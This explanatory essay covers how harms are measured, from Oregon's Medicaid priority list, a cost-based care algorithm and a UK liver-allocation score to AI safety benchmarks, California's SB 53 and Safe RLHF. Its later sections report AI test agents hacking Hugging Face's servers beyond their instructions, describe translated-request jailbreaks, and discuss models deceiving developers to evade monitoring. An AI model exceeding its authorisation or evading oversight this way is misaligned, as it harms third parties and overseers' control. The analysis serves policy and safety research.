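*C* is the treatment's cost, *NB* is its net benefit (the improvement in quality of life on a scale from 0 to 1), and *D* is the number of years the benefit lasts. The score is a cost per QALY, so the treatment with the lowest score ranks first.

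To estimate the net benefit, panels of clinicians judged how likely patients were to be dead, well or living with particular symptoms after five years, with and without treatment. The weights for the symptoms came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, who rated each symptom from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health).

The OTA works through the example of surgery for chronic middle-ear inflammation. The clinicians' estimates gave an average quality of life of 0.962 with surgery and 0.721 without it, a net benefit of 0.241. The surgery cost $1,500 and its benefit lasted 69 years:

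$1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69) = $90 per QALY

More than half of this benefit came from an estimate that 15% of untreated children would die within five years, compared with 1% of treated children. The commission later classed the condition as non-fatal, although under its own rule a condition counted as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients died. Errors like this were hard to avoid, because the commission had less than two years to assess almost all of medicine.

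### Why a tooth cap ranked beside an appendectomy

Oregon's preliminary list ranked dental caps about the same as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy (Baron and Ubel, *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, 2001). DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007) that correcting teeth displaced by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. They report that the ranking conflicted with every commissioner's judgment. The commission never sent it to the legislature.

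The formula can produce such a ranking even with accurate data. Suppose a tooth cap costs $50 and improves quality of life by 0.1 for five years, while an appendectomy costs $5,000 and gives someone who would have died 50 healthy years. Each costs $100 per QALY, and the formula counts capping 100 teeth as equal to saving one life. If the cap cost $40, it would rank above the appendectomy.

The result depends heavily on the weights for minor conditions. In Oregon's survey, being overweight or having acne on the face took 0.215 off a person's quality of life, so relieving five people of acne counted for slightly more than keeping one person alive for the same period. Baron and Ubel cite an experiment in which people rated life with a pea-sized hand cyst that hurt about once a month at 92 out of 100, which makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death. If people exaggerate small problems in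 this way, and the tooth cap really improves quality of life by only 0.02, the cap costs $500 per QALY and ranks well below the appendectomy.

Oregon's 1990 list was a poor test of cost-effectiveness. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the list with published estimates and found a rank correlation of −0.08, or almost no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.39 for the 1991 list, although the commission had by then stopped ranking by the cost-effectiveness formula.

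Others think better data would not have fixed the list. Hadorn argued that people want to give priority to anyone whose life is in danger, and that a ratio of cost to benefit leaves out this preference, known as the rule of rescue. According to a letter to the editor, *Cost Containment in Oregon*, the physician David Eddy blamed both faulty data and the omission of values such as the rule of rescue.

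Baron and Ubel also tested whether people pay less attention to cost when they look over a finished list. Seventy volunteers rated 16 treatments, taking the cost of each into account, and then saw the treatments ranked by their own ratings. The 47 who changed the order tended to move expensive treatments up. The effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.11 between cost and moving up, but it means a list can look wrong to people even when it follows from their own judgments. The commissioners' dismay is stronger evidence against the tooth cap's position on the list than against ranking by cost-effectiveness in general.

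### Moving treatments by hand

For its 1991 list, the commission sorted 709 condition-treatment pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery from an acute illness were at the top, and those that bring little or no improvement were at the bottom. The commission then ranked the treatments within each category by net benefit, without dividing by cost. Finally, the commissioners went through the list line by line and moved whatever seemed out of place.

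The OTA found that fewer than half of the treatments stayed within 25 lines of their calculated position, and nearly a quarter moved by at least 100. Cost also became a factor again at this stage. Of the 25 treatments that cost $100,000 or more, 15 fell by at least 100 lines.

The legislature agreed to fund the list down to line 587. The adjustments moved 30 treatments above that line, including medical care for Lyme disease and osteoporosis, and 30 below it, including liver transplants for liver cancer. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA's evaluation, concludes that net benefit had little influence on the final order, which depended mostly on each treatment's category.

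### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. On 3 August 1992, the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused permission because the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had come into effect the month before. He was ruling on the 1991 list, so his objection did not concern tooth caps or the ratio of cost to benefit.

The health department objected mainly to the telephone survey, arguing that people without a disability underrate life with one. The commission's own report acknowledged that people who had experienced a problem found it less severe than others did. Using a wheelchair or walker had a weight of 0.373, about the same as permanent stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea, at 0.370. Oregon had adapted its questions from a survey in San Diego, which gave the nearest equivalent a weight of only 0.060. The sixfold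 difference suggests that the survey's wording and format had a large effect, although the two figures are not fully comparable. The San Diego category also covered people who limped or had trouble climbing stairs, and researchers usually added its weight to a separate one for a symptom.

Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited influence on the ranking. That was true for most treatments, but by the state's own analysis, replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 lines, and one of them by 161.

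The department also objected that the state would pay for a liver transplant for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused the disease. That exclusion came from the commissioners, not the formula. They moved the transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis down to line 690 by hand, although category and net benefit alone would have placed it above line 587.

DiPrete and Coffman write that the department then insisted that Oregon drop the survey and consider only whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. Oregon won approval in March 1993, according to the state's *Prioritized List Overview*. With most measures of health outcomes forbidden, the commissioners relied more on their own judgment, which brought many of the public's values back into the list. Critics could not find and challenge a commissioner's judgment as they had the weight for a wheelchair.

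In 2006, the commission adopted a new formula:

score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need for medical care

The category weights run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. Total impact includes suffering and effects on other people, and cost only breaks ties. A condition that clears up by itself has a category weight of 5, so it can score at most 5 × 25 × 5 × 1 = 625. A fatal disease with a moderate impact and a moderately effective treatment might score 40 × 8 × 3 × 1 = 960. The State of Oregon reports that the commissioners needed to adjust fewer than 5% of the lines by hand. That is partly because the category weights already reflect their view of what matters most, so the few corrections do not independently confirm the ranking.

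The list may have saved less money than its designers hoped. DiPrete and Coffman report that paying for the funded part costs about 90% as much as paying for the whole list would, because much of the most expensive care ranks high. But they credit the plan with extending coverage to about 1.5 million people by 2007.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Oregon's commissioners could see tooth caps listed next to appendectomies, but the fault in a widely used American algorithm was harder to notice because it was in the quantity the algorithm predicted. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a large academic hospital that used the algorithm to select patients with complex illnesses for a care-management programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people in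 the United States each year.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those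 selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A test of the algorithm's cost predictions would have found little wrong. Among patients scoring in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

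All of these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, discrimination and distrust of doctors all contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the reason, untreated illness costs an insurer little, so a score based on cost is lower for patients who have trouble getting care.

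To test the effect of the label (the outcome an algorithm learns to predict), the team trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions algorithm was modestly worse at finding expensive patients. The group it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost algorithm.

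Doctors' reviews corrected only a little of the bias. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Obermeyer and colleagues. It then worked with them on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. That result comes from a test on existing data, so it does not show how many hospitals have changed what they use. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

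### A liver score that stops at five years

The United Kingdom used to offer donated livers to transplant centres by area, and each centre then chose a patient by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the country's organ donation service, introduced a national ranking for most livers from donors who die of brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as follows:

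score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The score is measured in days and cannot exceed five years. A patient who would live another 30 years after a transplant gets no more credit than one who would live exactly five.

Researchers calculated scores from the records of 1,808 patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. The median score was 1,317 for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, even though the two groups had equally severe liver disease. The model predicted that a typical younger patient would survive 861 days without a transplant and 1,573 of the next 1,826 days with one. For a typical older patient, it predicted 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 with one.

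Suppose that, after a transplant, the younger patient would live for 30 years and the older one for 12. The younger patient would gain about 27.6 years and the older one about 11.3, which reverses their ranking. The five-year limit is an error of omission if the aim is to add as many years of life as possible, but it may be reasonable if the aim is to save whoever would die soonest.

The limit does not explain why the model predicts that older patients will die so much sooner without a transplant. Age probably makes liver disease more dangerous, but the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. They also found that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. The American and Eurotransplant systems do not prioritize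 patients by age.

Patients with liver cancer face a related problem. The score has separate models for them, and they tend to join the list with better liver function. Bilirubin builds up in the blood as the liver fails, and NHS Blood and Transplant gives its reference patient with cancer a level of 22, compared with 62 for the one without. In a separate analysis of five-year benefit, most cancer patients gained between 0.12 and 1.96 years from a transplant, while most other patients gained between 2.48 and 3.45. Cancer patients usually gained more than other patients with equally poor liver function, so their generally better liver function explains much of the gap.

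A low score for a cancer patient may therefore be accurate over five years but misleading over a lifetime. If a patient would die of a tumour after four years without a transplant but live for 15 years with one, the transplant adds 11 years of life, but the score counts only the one that falls within the five-year limit. How often this happens depends on how fast tumours grow and how often they return after a transplant.

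The main defence of the scheme is that it directs livers to people who would otherwise die on the waiting list. Deaths on the list fell soon after it was introduced and became more even across age groups. The longer-term effect is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that in the years since the change, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly, which is reassuring because a scheme that favours very ill patients could have given livers to people too sick to benefit.

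The review follows patients for up to two years after they join the list and for one year after a transplant. It cannot show whether the scheme has shortened younger patients' lives by decades, because neither the review nor the score covers a period that long.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023, it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. Neither revision extended the five-year limit. The scheme protects one group that the score does not cover, patients with "variant syndromes", whose illness ordinary measures of liver failure can miss. It randomly allocates about 10% of the livers that reach this stage to these patients.

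### Which errors better data could fix

Several of these errors were in measurement or weighting, and more accurate data would have corrected them. Oregon could have checked its estimate of deaths from ear inflammation and asked people with disabilities to help set the weights. The British transplant service could improve its predictions of how long patients survive on the waiting list.

These three episodes show that improving a formula's accuracy can leave its most serious fault in place, because better data can't correct for what the formula omits. A perfect prediction of medical costs still gives no weight to untreated illness, and a perfect forecast of the next five years still excludes anything after that. Oregon's first formula also omitted the rule of rescue, which was a fault if one accepts that the rule should count. The formal model of incomplete objectives predicts that a stronger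 optimizer will do more damage in such cases, but none of the episodes tested that.

### Why a large burden does not justify a large budget

Hospitals that select patients for extra care by predicted need assume that the sickest will benefit most. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, need and benefit are different, and finding out who benefits requires estimating what the programme changes for each patient. Predicting illness instead of cost measures need better, but it does not identify who would benefit.

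A health ministry makes the same assumption about diseases if it divides its budget in proportion to their burden in DALYs. Suppose one disease causes a million DALYs a year and another causes 100,000, and each extra $1 million averts 200 DALYs from the first and 1,000 from the second. A ministry that divides $11 million this way will spend $10 million on the first and $1 million on the second, averting 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 DALYs. Spending everything on the second would avert 11,000 if returns did not diminish.

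Economists had set out the alternative long before the DALY existed. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977) proposed setting priorities by the ratio of net costs to net health benefits. That ratio does not include the size of a disease, although the size limits how much money a programme can usefully spend.

Setting budgets by burden totals can also penalise successful programmes. The totals count the illness that remains despite existing programmes, so a disease that vaccination has almost eliminated has a very small burden. A ministry that cut the vaccine budget to match would bring the disease back.

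The case for using burden totals is stronger in research. Nobody can calculate the cost-effectiveness of a treatment that does not exist yet, but cutting the burden of each disease in the example by a tenth would avert 100,000 DALYs from one and 10,000 from the other. The larger burden is a reason to look harder for a treatment, though a ministry would still have to consider the chance of finding one. Totals can also draw attention to conditions that planners have neglected, as they did for depression.

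Oregon's first list shows a risk of replacing burden totals with cost-effectiveness ratios. Ratios are the right measure for allocating a treatment budget, but each one depends on an estimate of what the treatment achieves, and a bad estimate can move a treatment hundreds of places in the ranking.

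## Which AI harms are tested for and reported

Developers of language models routinely cite safety benchmarks as evidence that a model is safe to release. A safety benchmark is a set of test requests with a rule for scoring the answers. Its designers go through much the same steps as the makers of a burden-of-disease statistic:

1. Categories: they list the harms to test for, such as fraud, hate speech and self-harm.
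2. Prompts: they write or collect requests for each category, such as a request for a scam email.
3. Grader: they choose who or what will judge the answers, usually a second language model with written instructions.
4. Score: they run the model on every prompt and add up the grader's verdicts, often as the percentage of answers that were unsafe.

The grader determines which responses count as unsafe, much as the cut-off in a trauma survey determines who counts as a case. Calculating the overall share of unsafe responses then gives each type of harm a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. Suppose a benchmark has 90 prompts that ask for insults and 10 that ask for help with a weapon. A model that writes nine insults and refuses everything else has an unsafe rate of 9%, while a model that helps with five weapons and refuses everything else has a rate of 5% and ranks as safer.

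### What 210 benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already knew and understood the risks they test. Of these, 170 (81%) test only known risks with prompts chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of a known risk, for instance by automatically rewording prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards. Five test for problems that researchers in other fields had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, such as a model performing worse on data unlike its training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

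Fixed tests of known risks are useful for comparing models, but people may wrongly take a good score to mean that a model is safe in general. Only 72 of the benchmarks state which risks they don't cover.

Few of the benchmarks measure how bad a harm is. In 166 benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass-fail rate. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgment or a language model's ratings, or give no reason.

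A pass-fail rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, and estimate the shares from a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But 5.93% of real requests were sexual, and only 0.05% were about self-harm. The formula therefore gives about 11 harmful answers about self-harm per million requests and about 9,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints 1,200 for sexual content, apparently because they swapped two of the shares.) Deciding which problem is bigger still requires a severity weight. At these rates, the two problems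 are equally large if one harmful answer about self-harm is as bad as about 800 involving sexual content.

The harm a chatbot could do also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good answer 12.5% of the time, so a benchmark score would have shown no difference between them. But the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate depends on rough assumptions about use.

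### The same answers under five graders

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open-source models on the prompts from five benchmarks, then scored the same answers with each benchmark's grader, giving 25 combinations of prompts and grader. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, so they might be expected to give similar results. The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

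| Grader | What it counts as unsafe | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 for breaking a usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The models' answers were identical in every row. Across the study, changing the grader typically moved a model's score more than changing the prompts did, with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points compared with 9.9. The difference held for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

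The choice of benchmark had little effect on which models ranked safest and least safe, but a large effect on the order of those in between. One model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking of 13. Someone choosing between two middling models could therefore reverse their order by picking another benchmark.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether benchmarks that share a harm category measure the same thing. If they do, two benchmarks' privacy rankings of the models should be more alike than one benchmark's rankings on privacy and on another harm. Instead, the average correlation was 0.29 between benchmarks on privacy and 0.69 between privacy and other harms within a benchmark. The same pattern held for hate, harassment and violence (0.39 and 0.72) and for political campaigning (0.37 and 0.76).

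Four of the ten categories passed: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. They passed narrowly, and even fraud, the clearest case, scored 0.84 against 0.81. Such high correlations between different harms suggest that the benchmarks may largely measure a general tendency to refuse.

The graders disagreed most about answers that discuss a harm without clearly helping someone cause it. If a model explains how security cameras can expose private information, some graders penalise the explanation, while others penalise it only if it includes step-by-step instructions. Researchers had the same difficulty in war zones, where survey results were more consistent about who had died than about who was traumatised.

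### A harm that is not on the list

Companies look for a model's weaknesses by red teaming, which means sending it requests designed to produce unsafe answers. Several studies have found that automated attackers discover more failures than people do, at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects that these comparisons count only the harms on a benchmark's list. A better attacker tests the listed harms more thoroughly, but testers who work from the list will miss any harm its designers left out.

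Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The devices showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on light-skinned people could not have revealed the error.

Gaikwad gave an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, 75 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, first in English and then in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English requests produced no unsafe answers. The translations produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), with at least five in each language. Gaikwad also tried requests for copyrighted text but excluded them because the model could recite song lyrics in English but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba, so its apparent good behaviour in Yoruba was due to a lack of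 ability.

The experiment is small, and its statistical test treats 375 translations of the same 75 requests as independent. A second model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones in Yoruba. The results are still good evidence that an English test can miss failures in other languages, but they are weaker evidence for the wider claim, because Gaikwad translated an existing list of harms and did not look for a missing category.

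Automation may be able to find some harms that existing tests miss. Yu and colleagues cite work in which language models wrote tests that uncovered new kinds of failure. Somebody still had to recognise the behaviour as harmful, which is easier for people who know the place where it does damage.

Developers can add harms to the list when users report them after a model's release. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. In 2023, a team got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with translated requests. The rate was far lower in the new experiment, though the models and methods differ. But public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they can miss the same harms that testing misses.

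### Which harms recur and which are rare

Harm lists differ partly because they classify different things. MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark for models that process images, has 13 categories based on the subject of a request, including illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud and economic harm. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which presents a Korean benchmark, argues that some of these overlap, since fraud is also an economic harm, and that the list omits the risks of treating a chatbot as a person and only partly covers weapons. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Its ten categories include risks from memory, interactions between agents and loss of control.

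A third kind of list sorts harms by how they affect people. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, used one with five types to classify 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics:

| Type of harm | Example | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Loss of privacy or control | 231 |
| Social system | Damage to society or the environment | 205 |
| Allocative | Unfair refusal of a loan | 198 |
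| Representational | Stereotyping | 104 |
| Quality of service | Working worse for some groups | 53 |

All 205 measures of harm to social systems concern either information, mainly whether people can understand how a system works, or environmental effects such as energy use. Rismani and colleagues found no measures of cultural, socio-economic or political harm, even though there is a category for these harms. The review covers papers up to 2023, so newer measures may have filled some of the gaps.

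It also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as the model, to harm that a user experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with any criterion for interpreting the result. A privacy score may therefore change without anyone knowing whether more people's secrets have been exposed.

Many benchmarks list fraud, hate speech, sexual content, violence, illegal activity and privacy as harms, partly because designers borrow from existing rules. The benchmark AIR 2024 takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The most complete of three earlier benchmarks covered 71% of AIR 2024's detailed categories, and the earlier lists left out harms such as discrimination and automated decision-making. But AIR 2024 will also leave out any harm that no government or company has written down yet.

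The recurring harms also tend to be things a user can request in a single message. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%) test isolated exchanges. Such tests cannot detect a dependence on a chatbot that develops over months, or a harm that is tiny in each conversation but large in total. For example, if a million students each get an acceptable essay and learn slightly less, a grader that reads one answer at a time will mark every essay as safe.

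Safety tests give uneven protection to people who don't use a system themselves. A test for scam emails protects the person who would have received one, but a test based on harmful requests does little for a job applicant whom a screening tool rejects unfairly, because the employer didn't ask for anything harmful. Fairness measures cover some of these cases, but researchers usually publish them separately from safety benchmarks.

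Benchmarks can also count too much. A grader may mark an answer as dangerous even if anyone could find the same information with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, would measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm:

uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance with ordinary tools

If 10% of volunteers can complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task using a search engine, and 30% can do it with the model, the uplift is 3. Uplift is closer to the harm that matters, but measuring it requires experiments with people, which take months. The result is also only useful if performance on the safe task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

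Even some of the gravest risks had little coverage until recently. *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks that European regulators want developers to assess. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The newer survey, which covers agent benchmarks rather than sets of questions, rates coverage of autonomy and control as moderate to high.

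### What California's law counts

Laws on the most advanced AI models start from the worst outcomes rather than from what users might ask for, as benchmarks do. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires the larger companies among them to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this means a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. The first is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The second is "more than one billion dollars" in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

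- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in 200 separate conversations, no single incident would pass 50, and encouraging suicide is not clearly among the three kinds of conduct. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, which resembles the uplift test. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government too, so deaths in a lawful military operation that used a model would not count.

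The law does not define "serious injury", so the phrase can be read to include or exclude psychological injury. Elsewhere the law uses the narrower phrase "bodily injury". The proportionality rule in the laws of war is also unclear on whether psychological injury counts.

That phrase appears in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers four events:

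- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, causing death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

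A single death can therefore be enough for a report, and the last event requires no injury at all.

### An attack below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. According to KQED, OpenAI had told them to hack as part of the test, but not to attack another company. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

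The law lists cyberattacks without human oversight, but this one did not qualify as a catastrophe because it did not injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The rule about deception might still have applied, depending on what the agents did to avoid OpenAI's controls and how much danger that showed. LawAI, which analyses AI law, considers it far from clear whether the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois covered the attack.

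The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, blamed the governor's earlier veto of a broader bill.

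### New York and the European Union

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. An early draft of SB 53 set its threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The choice of threshold affects which accidents count. One that seriously injured 80 people would fall below the draft's threshold but above SB 53's final one.

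The EU's AI Act has no minimum number of victims. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

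The definitions give different results for the same events, assuming that each law covers the developer.

| Event | Reportable in California? | EU serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone causes $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model and one person dies | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot contributes to 200 separate suicides | Probably not | Possibly, case by case |
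| A hiring system illegally rejects women | No | Yes |
| Millions of people gradually lose trust in accurate news | No | Probably not |

The European definition covers more harms, but it requires more judgment. Someone must decide whether a chatbot indirectly led to a suicide or whether harm to a river was serious. The definition also depends on an identifiable incident or malfunction, so gradual harm from a system that works as intended is still hard to report.

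Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which are classed under the act as posing "systemic risk". Developers who sign that chapter must assess four named risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Manipulation comes closest to a collective harm, because it includes attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have more discretion over these, so they are likely to focus mostly on the four named risks.

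### The case for thresholds that people can count

A regulator and a company can usually agree on whether more than 50 people were hurt, but they would struggle to agree on whether a model had weakened a culture. If a law's categories are vague, companies may report everything or nothing, and courts may hesitate to punish them. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

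There is also a good reason to give severe risks their own category. A disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. In most years it causes none, so a regulator who ranked harms by past incidents would ignore it until it happened. A separate category makes companies assess the risk beforehand.

The argument from enforceability is stronger for incidents than for risks. Nobody can count a "foreseeable and material" risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets each large developer define the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous.

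A harm that one law does not cover may fall under another. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the security incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit can punish a company after an attack becomes public, but it does not ensure that officials learn of later attacks.

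SB 53 is partly a way to gather information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law as a source of evidence for later policy and adds that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A state that gives priority to catastrophes has reason to collect reports of attacks that did little damage, since they may be the best available evidence of how a catastrophe could begin.

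## How scored harms enter the training of AI models

Developers can use harm categories to train a model as well as to test it. Test verdicts end up in a report, but verdicts given during training change the model. If the grader misses or undervalues a harm during training, that error can affect every answer the model later gives.

A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. Basic RLHF gives each answer a single score. An annotator comparing a detailed but dangerous answer with a safe but useless one has to decide, without guidance, how much the danger matters.

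### Fourteen categories and one cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave helpfulness and harm separate scores. Their method has four steps:

1. Label: crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. Rank: they compare answers to the same request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. Score: a reward model learns to predict the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns to predict the harm rankings and the safety labels.
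4. Update: an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

Both scoring models turn comparisons into numbers with the same formula. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the scores of two answers, then:

P(annotators prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)))

If the gap between the scores of answers A and B is 1, 73% of annotators are expected to prefer A, and if it is 2, 88% are. Burden-of-disease researchers used a very similar curve to turn judgments about who is healthier into disability weights. The cost model also needs a zero point, which comes from the safety labels. Answers labeled harmful should get a positive cost, and answers labeled harmless should get a negative one.

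The 14 categories become one number, with no separate weight for fraud or self-harm. Annotators only rank answers to the same request, so they seldom compare one kind of harm with another, and the resulting scale is unreliable for judging whether an insult is worse than a scam.

During the update, each answer's score is:

score = reward − λ × cost

Here λ is the weight on harm. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.5, the detailed answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 1. If λ is 1, the detailed answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 1.5, so the model learns to refuse. The developer sets a limit on the average cost, and the algorithm raises λ when the average is above that limit and lowers it when the average is below.

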